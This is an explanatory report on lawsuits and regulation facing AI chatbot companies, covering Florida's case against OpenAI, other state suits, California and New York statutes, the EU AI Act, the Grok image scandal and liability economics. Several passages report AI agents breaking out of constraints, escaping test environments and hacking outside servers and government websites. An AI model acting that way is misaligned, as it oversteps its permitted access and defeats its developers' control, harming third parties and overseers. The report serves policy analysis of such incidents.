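Florida says in its complaint that it has personal knowledge of the defendants' public statements and makes every other allegation "upon information and belief". Lawyers use this phrase for things they believe but can't yet vouch for. Using it is common and legitimate at this stage, but it means nearly everything Florida alleges about OpenAI's internal conduct still needs proof.

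The complaint has well over a hundred footnotes, which cite news articles, academic studies, company web pages, private lawsuits and testimony from Elon Musk's trial against OpenAI. None appears to cite a document that Florida obtained with a subpoena. Even for the Florida State gunman's conversations, the source is a separate complaint that Vandana Joshi, a victim's widow, had filed three weeks earlier, although the Florida Attorney General announced on 1 June that state prosecutors had reviewed the chat logs.

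Attorney General James Uthmeier describes the evidence differently, saying in Fox Business' *Florida AG says OpenAI 'exposed' to billions in potential damages* that "our evidence shows countless examples" of ChatGPT helping people to hurt themselves or others. Florida may be withholding material to protect its criminal investigation or because the files are confidential. Or it may have had little to withhold, since it sued within a few months of opening the investigation. Judging by the complaint alone, a private law firm with a good research team could have written most of the case.

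OpenAI has mostly defended itself in public statements so far. A spokesperson said that ChatGPT gave the gunman "factual responses" available from public sources and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity", according to WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. The statement responds to the shooting allegations but not to the claim that OpenAI misled parents.

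### The fight over which court

Florida wrote its complaint to keep the case in state court. A defendant can usually move, or "remove", a case to federal court if the claims arise under federal law, so Florida states that it is suing "exclusively under the laws of the State of Florida" and disclaims any federal claim that someone might read into the text.

Florida's law treats a breach of certain other consumer protection rules as a breach of its own. The rules in Count IV come from the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), the federal law on data about children under 13. OpenAI removed the case to federal court on 2 July, arguing that Count IV really arises under federal law and raises a new question about how COPPA applies to AI, according to Tom's Hardware.

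The case went to Judge Aileen Cannon in Fort Pierce. On 10 July Florida asked her to return it to state court and make OpenAI pay the costs (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). The state argued that COPPA was only one of several theories behind its consumer protection claims. It called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and "preposterous" and accused the company of trying to delay the case (Mealey's, *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It*, 2026).

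Cannon sent the case back to state court in September. She ruled that she had no jurisdiction over state consumer protection claims based on a breach of federal law, and that "complete preemption" didn't apply, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). Complete preemption is a rare rule under which a federal law takes over a subject so thoroughly that even a state claim counts as federal. OpenAI can still raise ordinary preemption as a defence in state court by arguing that COPPA overrides Florida's claims.

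The case spent about ten weeks in federal court without any decision about ChatGPT. The ruling could still help the states that sued OpenAI in their own courts in October, though it doesn't bind judges elsewhere. Florida had lost a similar argument a year earlier, when a different federal judge refused to send its case against Snap, the maker of Snapchat, back to state court.

### The attempt to stop new models

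On 28 September, with the case back in state court, Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction. Until the case ends, it would bar OpenAI and Altman from developing AI models without guardrails from a third party and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. In his earlier Fox Business interview, he had asked only that children use ChatGPT with parental controls.

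The motion relies heavily on events after June. It describes OpenAI's systems breaking out of their constraints, hacking into other organisations' servers and getting into government websites, sometimes without the company's knowledge (Sutton, 2026, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*). Uthmeier says OpenAI has admitted that it can't regulate its own technology (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*).

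*Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026), Slashdot's repost of an Ars Technica report, quotes Florida calling OpenAI "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand of man". The state also cites an open letter from 1,300 AI industry employees and a warning about losing control of AI in the very near term from Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had just joined OpenAI's board. Christiano's warning is good evidence that someone senior at OpenAI takes the danger seriously, but it is a prediction about AI in general, and a court deciding a nuisance claim will want to know what OpenAI has done to Florida or is about to do.

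To get a temporary injunction in Florida, a plaintiff normally has to show that it will probably win the case, that it will otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair, and that the order would serve the public interest. Courts often presume such harm when a government is enforcing a statute. Florida's bigger problem is probably that its motion doesn't match its June complaint. The complaint is mainly about ChatGPT's responses to users and OpenAI's public statements, and it doesn't include a request to stop the company from developing models. OpenAI can also argue that a county judge in Florida shouldn't control research in California.

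Keeping minors off ChatGPT fits the original complaint much better, but it raises a free speech problem. In August 2025 Judge Mark Walker refused to order Snapchat to remove Florida's children because the state law behind the request was probably unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court* (2025). Three months later, a federal appeals court let Florida enforce that law while the litigation continued, so OpenAI can't count on a similar ruling. But Uthmeier is asking a judge to create a restriction, whereas Florida's legislature had voted for the one on Snapchat.

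The regulation and lawsuit tracker Digital Policy Alert lists the motion as still under deliberation in *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on it by early December 2026. A narrower request, such as an order to stop calling ChatGPT safe for teenagers, would be easier to grant because it would target the conduct that consumer protection law covers most clearly.

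### The criminal investigation

Uthmeier's office opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026, after prosecutors read the Florida State gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. The investigation is separate from the civil case. Florida would have much more to prove in a criminal trial, because it would need to convince a jury beyond a reasonable doubt.

Under Florida law, anyone who aids, abets or counsels another person in a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it. If a friend had given the gunman the answers ChatGPT gave, knowing what he planned and wanting him to succeed, prosecutors could charge the friend with murder. But the law doesn't treat ChatGPT as a person, and a company acts through its employees, so prosecutors would have to find someone at OpenAI who meant to help the gunman. If nobody there read his messages before the attack, they won't find one. According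 to Law360, OpenAI says in one of the private suits that it could not have known what he planned.

Prosecutors could instead charge manslaughter by culpable negligence, which doesn't require intent to kill. They would have to show reckless disregard for human life, which is much worse than ordinary carelessness. A memo in which an executive dismissed a warning that ChatGPT was helping people plan shootings might be enough, but a decision to shorten testing probably wouldn't be. Prosecutors would also have to show that OpenAI caused the deaths even though another person chose to kill.

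Florida has tried something like this before. In 1996, a ValuJet plane crashed in the Everglades, killing 110 people. Prosecutors charged SabreTech, a maintenance company that had mishandled oxygen generators carried on the plane, with murder and manslaughter. They dropped those charges in 2001, and the company pleaded no contest to a hazardous waste charge. Corporate manslaughter cases can succeed when the physical cause is clearer. Pacific Gas and Electric pleaded guilty to 84 counts of manslaughter in 2020 after its power line started a wildfire in California.

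A criminal investigation can be useful even without a conviction, because prosecutors can get search warrants and a company has no right to withhold documents on the ground that they would incriminate it. Florida does not appear to have charged OpenAI or any of its employees.

### Kentucky and the other states

Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, about five months before Florida sued OpenAI. Its attorney general, Russell Coleman, accused the company of presenting its platform as harmless entertainment while its chatbots exposed children to sexual content and encouraged self-harm. His case is narrower than Florida's. It is mainly about children and relies on Kentucky's consumer protection and data privacy laws. Kentucky's consumer protection statute defines "unfair" as "unconscionable", a harder standard to meet than Florida's three-part test, so the deception claims may matter more.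 Coleman can point to specific falsehoods, since some characters told users they were real people or licensed therapists. Character.AI will say that it put disclaimers in its chats and that users wrote many of the characters.

Utah sued Snap even earlier, in June 2025, over several features of Snapchat, including My AI, a chatbot built into an app that many teenagers already had. The state accused Snap of releasing My AI without enough testing and of misleading users about its safety and about what happened to their data. Utah can compare what Snap promised with what My AI did, and doesn't have to connect the chatbot to a death.

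The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 made similar claims about teenagers and misleading safety statements, and Oregon followed in November. Because each state is using its own statute in its own courts, OpenAI could lose in Arizona and win in Kansas on much the same facts. Separate cases also give each side several chances to find a judge who agrees with it about whether a phrase like "safe by default" is puffery.

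California's November suit has more in common with Florida's September motion, because both rely on what OpenAI's agents did to other people's computers. California built its whole complaint around the agents, whereas Florida is trying to fit them into a case about chats. California can also cite what OpenAI told the state about losing control of the agents in testing.

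## Regulators that enforce rules written in advance

Florida has to persuade a judge that the words "safe by default" would mislead a reasonable parent. New York's attorney general has an easier job enforcing the state's law on AI companions. New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires operators to notify users that they aren't communicating with a human. The notice must appear when a conversation begins, though no more than once a day, and then at least every three hours. An investigator could check a chatbot for this notice in an afternoon. If it doesn't appear, the company has broken the law, even if every user knew the chatbot was a machine and nobody was harmed.

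### What changes when the duty comes first

In a negligence case, the jury must decide what a careful company would have done. A statute can specify this in advance, so the enforcer has to show only that the law covers the company and that the company violated it. A government usually doesn't have to prove that a chatbot caused a death.

Families gain less from rules written in advance. SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, lets people sue only if they suffer "injury in fact as a result of a violation", according to *SB 300 (Padilla)*, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a follow-up bill. If a chatbot skipped its reminders and a teenager later died, his parents would still have to prove that the missing reminders caused the death. A clear breach would spare them most of the argument about reasonable care, because California courts presume negligence when a defendant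 breaks a law meant to prevent that kind of harm to that kind of person.

A company can also use the rules in its defence. If it met every requirement of SB 243, it can tell the jury so. Compliance doesn't normally defeat a negligence claim, but jurors may find it persuasive.

### Who enforces what

| Law | Main duties | Who can bring a case | Maximum penalty or award | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
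| SB 243 (California) | Keep a suicide protocol, disclose that the chatbot is AI, protect known minors | People injured by a violation | Actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees | 1 January 2026 |
| SB 53 (California) | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| AI Companion Models Law (New York) | Disclose that the companion is AI, refer suicidal users to crisis services | Attorney general | $15,000 a day | 5 November 2025 |
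| RAISE Act (New York) | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents within 72 hours | Attorney general | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Document the model; for the most capable, also test it and reduce serious risks | European Commission, through its AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Commission can enforce since 2 August 2026 |
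| EU AI Act, banned practices | Don't offer AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, among other bans | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Ban on sexual images since 2 December 2026 |

SB 243 is the only one of the four state laws that lets injured users sue over violations. It doesn't name a regulator, though the attorney general can probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers breaches of most other statutes. Operators must publish their suicide protocols, and from July 2027 they must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data online. Some of the protections for minors apply only if the operator knows that the user is a minor, so a company may have fewer duties if it never asks users' ages. Late amendments "significantly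 narrow" the bill's requirements and remove outside audits, according to the floor analysis, California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025).

New York's AI companion law covers users of all ages. The state's attorney general can seek an injunction against an operator that is "about to violate" the law, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. Penalties go to a suicide prevention fund, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. A full year of violations would cost a company at most about $5.5 million.

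SB 53 and the RAISE Act address much larger disasters. SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which train models with very large amounts of computing power, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident, so a series of separate suicides linked to a chatbot would not count.

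A company breaks SB 53 if it fails to follow its own framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). The company therefore writes much of the rule that the state enforces. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. If the state sued, it would have to argue about what OpenAI's framework means, and OpenAI can rewrite that framework.

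The reporting duty has a large gap too. As enacted, SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. Most of the 80-odd losses of control that OpenAI described to California's attorney general may therefore have fallen outside the duty. Legislators had narrowed some categories of incident in earlier drafts to those that cause actual harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The public won't see the reports companies file, because SB 53 exempts them from public records requests (CalMatters), but it will get an anonymised annual summary starting in 2027 (ZwillGen).

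New York's legislature passed a tougher version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, with penalties of up to $30 million. That December, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it in exchange for changes that brought it close to SB 53, including the lower penalties in the table. The main remaining difference is that developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident in New York, compared with normally 15 days in California.

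None of the four state laws appears to have produced a penalty yet.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission has stronger powers over AI models than any American state. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine their makers. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. An incomplete or misleading answer to such a request is itself a breach, for which a company can be fined. California, by contrast, would have needed a judge to force OpenAI to give better answers to its subpoenas.

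The Act's first real test concerns the AI agents that attacked outside organisations in 2026. In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. By mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, but it was unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment (Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026)). The Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, so the companies can argue that their agents were still in testing. The Commission can answer that a model is no longer just being tested once it breaks into someone else's servers, but the Act's text doesn't make this clear.

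The Act does less for someone hurt by a chatbot. It bans AI that exploits a person's age or disability to distort their behaviour, but only if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, so causation can still be disputed. Victims can complain to a regulator but can't claim compensation under the Act. They may have a better claim under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, courts must presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered.

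### Four responses to Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, people on X could ask Grok to undress the person in a photograph, and Grok would post the result publicly. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. "At least" is too confident, because the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that number from a sample. Four sets of enforcers responded to this conduct within a month.

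| Enforcer | Legal basis | Opened | Main steps | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator | Online Safety Act 2023 | 12 January 2026 | Binding information requests, audit of X and Grok | No provisional finding |
| California's attorney general | State laws on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material | 14 January | Cease-and-desist letter | No known court ruling |
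| Private plaintiffs | Product liability and other torts | From 15 January | Lawsuits, including proposed class actions | No known judgment |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | 26 January | Formal proceedings | No decision |

Ofcom has to show that X failed to properly assess the risk of illegal content or to take proportionate measures against it. A week after opening the case, Ofcom sent X information requests, which the company must answer accurately and on time or face a fine (Ofcom, 2026). In February and March, Ofcom's researchers tested Grok on X using the regulator's own accounts and devices (Digital Policy Alert).

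But Ofcom could investigate only part of what happened. The Online Safety Act mainly covers content that users share with each other or find through search. The Act applies if Grok posts a sexual deepfake on X, but if the separate Grok app makes the same image for one person, Ofcom can at most enforce age checks for pornography. Ofcom said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the app.

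In October Ofcom narrowed the case. It had found that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age, and X fixed this immediately. Ofcom then dropped the part of the case about X's duties to protect children, without deciding whether X had broken them, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom says the flaw had no direct connection to the reports about Grok. It is still gathering evidence about the images, and could fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

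The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to assess a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical impact on their risks. The European Commission is investigating whether X did this for Grok and submitted the report (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assesses Grok. X could argue that Grok is a separate service or that adding it didn't change the risks enough to require an assessment. Vergnolle rejects the first argument because Grok is either part of X or a system related to it, and the law covers both.

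Even so, the Commission had not reached a decision after ten months. Its other cases have also been slow. It opened a case against Meta in April 2024 and reached preliminary findings on scam advertisements only on 3 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). An earlier case against X, on matters other than Grok, led to a €120 million fine after two years. Seven months later, the Commission accepted X's plan to fix the breaches, according to Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026).

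In California, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation of xAI on 14 January and sent a cease-and-desist letter two days later. He demanded that the company stop making and distributing the images and gave it five days to confirm that it had acted. xAI could legally have ignored the letter, but Bonta could send it before completing his investigation, whereas Ofcom and the Commission must complete theirs before they reach a final decision. X had already announced new limits on Grok's image editing on 14 January, when several governments were threatening action, so the letter's additional effect is unknown.

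Private plaintiffs were nearly as fast. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Elon Musk, sued xAI in New York on 15 January over sexualised images of her. xAI sued her in Texas, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring any case there. Other plaintiffs accuse the company of training Grok on child sexual abuse material or of leaving out "industry-standard guardrails", according to Vergnolle. Causation is much easier for these plaintiffs to prove than for the families in the suicide cases, because the image itself is the injury and X's records should show who asked for it and what Grok produced. These plaintiffs are also the only people in the table seeking compensation for themselves.

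Some of the most relevant rules took effect too late to apply to what Grok did in January. The Take It Down Act, a US federal law, requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a victim's request, but platforms had until May 2026 to set up a system for doing so. The EU's ban on AI that makes such images began on 2 December 2026. It covers realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, as well as child sexual abuse material (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Providers of general image generators must now build in technical safeguards (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The Commission may also have trouble enforcing the ban against smaller companies. Nine of the ten most popular "nudification" sites were still accessible in the EU after it began (NewsIreland.EU, 2026, *EU bans AI ‘nudification’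 but apps still online*).

### Italy's bans on Replika and ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has acted much faster than Ofcom or the Commission. It enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which lets it order a company to stop using personal data during an investigation. A chatbot can't work without its users' data, so such an order amounts to a temporary ban.

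It used this power in February 2023 against Replika, a companion chatbot made by the American company Luka. The app asked new users for a name, email address and gender but didn't check their age, and it gave sexual replies that were unsuitable for children. The Garante reasoned that Luka had no legal basis for using children's data, since a child can't make a valid contract. That June it agreed to lift the ban if Luka met certain conditions. In April 2025 it fined the company €5 million after finding that the age checks were still inadequate.

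The Garante acted against ChatGPT on 30 March 2023, ten days after the data leak that the FTC later asked OpenAI about. It objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training on personal data, told people too little about it and didn't check ages. OpenAI blocked Italian users, agreed to several changes and restored the service four weeks later. In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine and ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned.

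A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. By then the ban had long since led OpenAI to make changes to get back into Italy, and the annulment couldn't undo them. Ofcom defends its slower process by saying that it wants decisions that are "robust, effective, and that they stick". That is a sensible aim for a large fine, but a weaker reason to wait when a product is producing abusive images every minute. The Italian cases suggest that a regulator can order a temporary halt first and argue about the penalty later. But a mistaken halt could cut millions of people off from a useful product before the company had a proper hearing.

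### Do the rules go out of date?

Britain's Parliament passed the Online Safety Act almost a year after ChatGPT appeared, yet the Act leaves out many chatbots. Ofcom says the Act doesn't regulate a chatbot that talks only to one user at a time, doesn't search multiple websites and can't generate pornography. A companion chatbot that encouraged a teenager to kill himself could meet all these conditions. His parents could still sue, because negligence law doesn't depend on whether legislators foresaw the technology.

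Legislators can update a law. The British government promised in February 2026 to bring all chatbots under the rules on illegal content. The EU banned sexual deepfakes less than a year after the Grok scandal, in a package that Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes as the first formal amendments to the AI Act. But reopening a law also gives companies a chance to weaken it. The same package postponed many duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

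Another solution is to write broad duties and let a regulator supply the details. The Digital Services Act doesn't mention Grok or image generators, but its duty to assess risks probably covers both. Ofcom can revise its codes of practice without a new Act, and in September 2026 it gave companies a few weeks to introduce measures against intimate deepfakes (Ofcom, 2026). But lawyers can argue more about "take proportionate measures" than about "tell users every three hours", so broad duties bring back much of the uncertainty of a negligence case. For chatbots, a broad duty with detailed codes still seems better than a fixed list, because companies change their models every few months.

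### Can regulators understand what they regulate?

An AI company knows far more about its models than any official does, and it can pay engineers many times a civil servant's salary. In 2025 the EU's AI Office had a little over 125 staff for all its work, many of them lawyers and policy officials. The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, according to Mätzler.

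How much technical expertise matters depends on the rule. A regulator doesn't need any to see that a company hasn't published its suicide protocol. Judging whether the protocol works in long conversations is harder, though Ofcom's audit of Grok shows that a regulator can learn quite a lot by using the product as a customer would. Judging whether a developer can keep control of a new model is very difficult, because outsiders may need access to the model and to the company's own test results. The AI Act lets the Commission demand such access and appoint independent experts to help.

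In lawsuits, judges and jurors usually know less about AI than a specialist regulator does, and they rely on expert witnesses whom the two sides choose and pay. A regulator also keeps what it learns from one case to the next. Companies can be short of safety staff too. Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

### Does compliance become paperwork?

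X's reports are a clear example of this worry. The company filed them every year, as the law requires. In one, according to Vergnolle, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still classed its spread as a "low risk item". In *Working Law* (2016), the sociologist Lauren Edelman described a similar pattern in how American employers responded to civil rights law. The employers created policies and complaint procedures, and judges gradually accepted these as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they worked.

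SB 243 and SB 53 are open to the same criticism because they rely heavily on documents companies write about themselves. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, according to another analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final law doesn't. Audits would probably help but wouldn't fully solve the problem. The Digital Services Act requires an independent audit each year, and X still left Grok out of its reports.

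The paperwork does have an important use as evidence, because a company that has written down a risk can't easily claim later that it didn't know. In its findings against Meta, the Commission noted that the risk of scam advertisements stayed largely unchanged through the company's first four annual reports. Leaving out an obvious danger, as X did with Grok, can itself be a breach. But this deters companies only if a regulator reads the reports soon after they arrive and tests the product against them. The Commission opened its Grok case only after the images had spread.

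## Damages, penalties and deterrence

Civil penalties go to the government, so injured people usually have to sue for compensation themselves. But a government can base a penalty on harm to thousands of users, and an injunction can require a company to change its product even for people who have never heard of the case.

### What a family can recover

A plaintiff who wins gets compensatory damages, which are meant to make up for the harm. For someone who survived a delusion, these can cover hospital bills, lost wages and suffering. After a death, state law determines which losses count. A 16-year-old usually has no salary, so most of his parents' award has to be for non-financial losses. California lets parents recover for the loss of a child's love and companionship but not for their own grief. Florida does let the parents of a minor recover for their mental pain.

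A jury can add punitive damages if the company behaved especially badly. California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, which is a higher standard of proof than compensation requires. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution allows few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation.

Families can also ask for an injunction, a court order about the company's future conduct, but they may drop that request in return for a larger payment. In federal court, a plaintiff seeking an injunction generally has to show that they personally face future harm. That is difficult for parents if the child who died was the family's only user.

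### The Character.AI settlements

On 7 January 2026, a court filing in Megan Garcia's case announced a "mediated settlement in principle", according to AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026). The settlement covered her claims against Character.AI, its two founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, ABC17 News reports.

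The public learned which cases were ending, but the parties didn't disclose how much the families would get or how Google and Character.AI would divide the payment. The agreements still needed final terms and court approval when AFP reported them. About a week later, Character.AI and the Social Media Victims Law Center, which represented the families, promised in a joint statement to keep working together on young people's safety, but an attorney general can't enforce such a promise.

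Google's involvement may have mattered a lot to the families, because Character.AI was bankrupt nine months later and Google can afford almost any award. The settlements are a weaker warning to other chatbot companies because the amounts are secret. A company deciding how much to spend on age checks would learn more from a published figure than from knowing only that a rival paid.

### Contingency fees and the cost of suing

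An injured person's lawyers usually charge a contingency fee, typically between a third and 40% of the winnings, and get no fee if they lose. American courts don't usually make the losing side pay the winner's lawyers, so the fee comes out of the client's compensation. A family that wins $3 million could pay $1.2 million of it in fees.

A family without savings can therefore sue only if a lawyer thinks the case is a good investment. Suppose a case would cost $3 million to take to trial and has a 30% chance of winning $6 million (these numbers are invented). A 40% fee would be $2.4 million if the case won, or $720,000 on average. A lawyer with only that case would turn it down. If 33 families shared the same company documents and expert witnesses, the cost of each case might fall to $300,000, and all of them would be worth bringing.

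Being able to share the cost of expert witnesses is a big advantage of coordinating the San Francisco cases against OpenAI. That cost also explains why people with milder injuries may never sue. Someone who spent a month in a delusion and then recovered might have a claim worth $50,000, which could be less than one expert witness charges.

States have to pay for their cases too, and some hire private firms. New Mexico's own lawyers worked with the law firm Motley Rice on the state's case against Meta. Another firm, Edelson, represented five of the governments that settled with Meta that August (Edelson, 2026). Alabama used its own staff and will keep all of its $117 million share, according to the Alabama Attorney General (2026).

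### When a safeguard pays for itself

Suppose a safeguard would cost a company *c* dollars a year and prevent *d* serious injuries a year, each causing *H* dollars of harm. The safeguard is worthwhile to society if *c* is less than *d × H*.

The company doesn't pay for every injury, though. If *q* is the chance that an injury leads to payment, the safeguard saves the company only *d × H × q*. A company that cares only about money will therefore adopt it if:

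*c < d × H × q*

When *q* is low, a safeguard can be well worth having and still lose the company money. To see how, take a system that notices when a long conversation has turned to suicide and brings in a human counsellor. All the numbers here are invented:

- The system costs $20 million a year.
- It prevents five deaths a year.
- Each death does $10 million of harm.
- Half of the families find the conversations, 40% of those families sue, and half of those who sue get paid. So *q* is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%.

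The system costs $20 million and prevents $50 million of harm. But it reduces the company's payments to families by only $5 million, so a company interested only in profit would leave it out. The system would pay for itself only if *q* were above 40%.

Punitive damages and civil penalties can make up for a low *q*. Suppose the company also advertises its chatbot as safe for teenagers, and state law sets a penalty of $10,000 per violation. If a court counted each of 10,000 misled teenagers as one violation, the penalty would total $100 million. With a 25% chance that the state sues and wins, the expected penalty is $25 million.

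| What the company expects to face without the safeguard | Expected cost | Does a $20 million safeguard pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation only | $5 million | No |
| Compensation plus equal punitive damages | $10 million | No |
| Compensation plus punitive damages nine times as large | $50 million | Yes |
| Compensation plus a civil penalty for each misled teenager | $30 million | Yes |

The civil penalty has two weaknesses. If the court counted ten false advertisements as violations instead of 10,000 teenagers, the penalty would be $100,000, which the company could ignore. The company could also escape the penalty by deleting the claim that its chatbot is safe, which costs far less than hiring counsellors. The penalty therefore encourages the company to build the safeguard only if it needs the claim to win customers. An injunction requiring the safeguard works more directly.

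Companies have reasons besides damages and penalties to be careful. Deaths bring terrible publicity, and most employees presumably don't want their product to hurt anyone. But an executive who plans to sell shares next year may not worry much about a trial three years away.

Too much liability can also do harm. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) quotes John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, who argues against strict liability for AI. He worries that courts would discourage systems that do much more good than harm, because courts see the person a system hurt but not the people it helped. If a chatbot comforts a million lonely people, the company that makes it can't charge them for all that benefit, but under strict liability the company might have to pay for every death that a defect caused. This is a good reason to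 be careful with strict liability, but a weaker objection to negligence claims, in which a jury can consider what a safeguard would have cost. It hardly applies to cheap measures such as a clear warning to parents.

### Shavell's four conditions

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, argues that four conditions determine when society should control a risk through lawsuits and when it should write rules in advance: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it would face a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

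Lawsuits work well when a company understands its risks better than a regulator does, because the threat of damages gives it a reason to use what it knows. OpenAI can study how ChatGPT behaves across a huge number of conversations, while a legislator who requires chatbots to show a reminder every three hours is partly guessing. But a company that expects to avoid paying damages has less reason to study a danger, and a regulator can require it to investigate.

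Rules work better than the threat of damages when a company couldn't pay for the harm it might do. A company worth $100 million can't lose more than that, so it has no more financial reason to prevent a $1 billion disaster than a $100 million one. Google and Meta could easily pay for a wrongful death, but Character.AI's bankruptcy shows that smaller companies may not be able to. Even OpenAI might be unable to pay for an attack that killed thousands of people.

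The chance that a company will escape a lawsuit is probably the strongest reason to regulate chatbots. Several obstacles lower *q*, the probability that a company is sued for harm it caused. A family may never find the user's conversations with the chatbot, and an adult user may have agreed to arbitration. If a chatbot makes many people a little lonelier, or slightly raises the risk of suicide, nobody may be able to prove that it harmed them in particular.

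Lawsuits are usually cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts get involved only after something has gone wrong, whereas a regulator also has to check careful companies. The advantage is smaller for chatbots, since a single trial can take weeks and require experts on both software and psychiatry. A regulator can cheaply check whether companies follow a simple disclosure rule, but testing whether a powerful new model is safe before release costs much more.

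These conditions suggest that chatbot companies should face both lawsuits and rules. Shavell reached a similar conclusion about accidents in general in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984). He argued that using both is usually better than relying on one, because regulators lack perfect information and companies can escape damages or fail to pay them.

A state's consumer protection lawsuit has some of the advantages of each system, because the state can wait until it has evidence of what a company did but doesn't need an injured person to come forward.

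### What counts as a violation in Florida

The Florida Senate's *2023 Florida Statutes* (2023) sets a penalty of "not more than $10,000 for each such violation", and Counsel Stack's *Florida Statutes* (2026) lists the same amount. A related section raises the maximum to $15,000 when a company victimises people who are 60 or older or have a disability. The money goes to the state's general fund. A court can waive the penalty if the company has already fully compensated the consumers it injured.

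The penalty applies to a "method, act, or practice" that breaks the law, but it's unclear from this wording how many violations a company commits when it makes one false claim to a million people. Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI could therefore be worth almost nothing or an enormous sum. The table is based on an assumed 2 million users in the state, 20,000 of them under 13, which is consistent with the Florida Attorney General's rough figures. Each total is compared with the $10 billion in revenue that The Next Web reported for OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026.

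| What the court counts | Violations | Maximum penalty | Time OpenAI needs to take in that much |
|---|---|---|---|
| One advertising campaign | 1 | $10,000 | 8 seconds |
| Ten false statements | 10 | $100,000 | 80 seconds |
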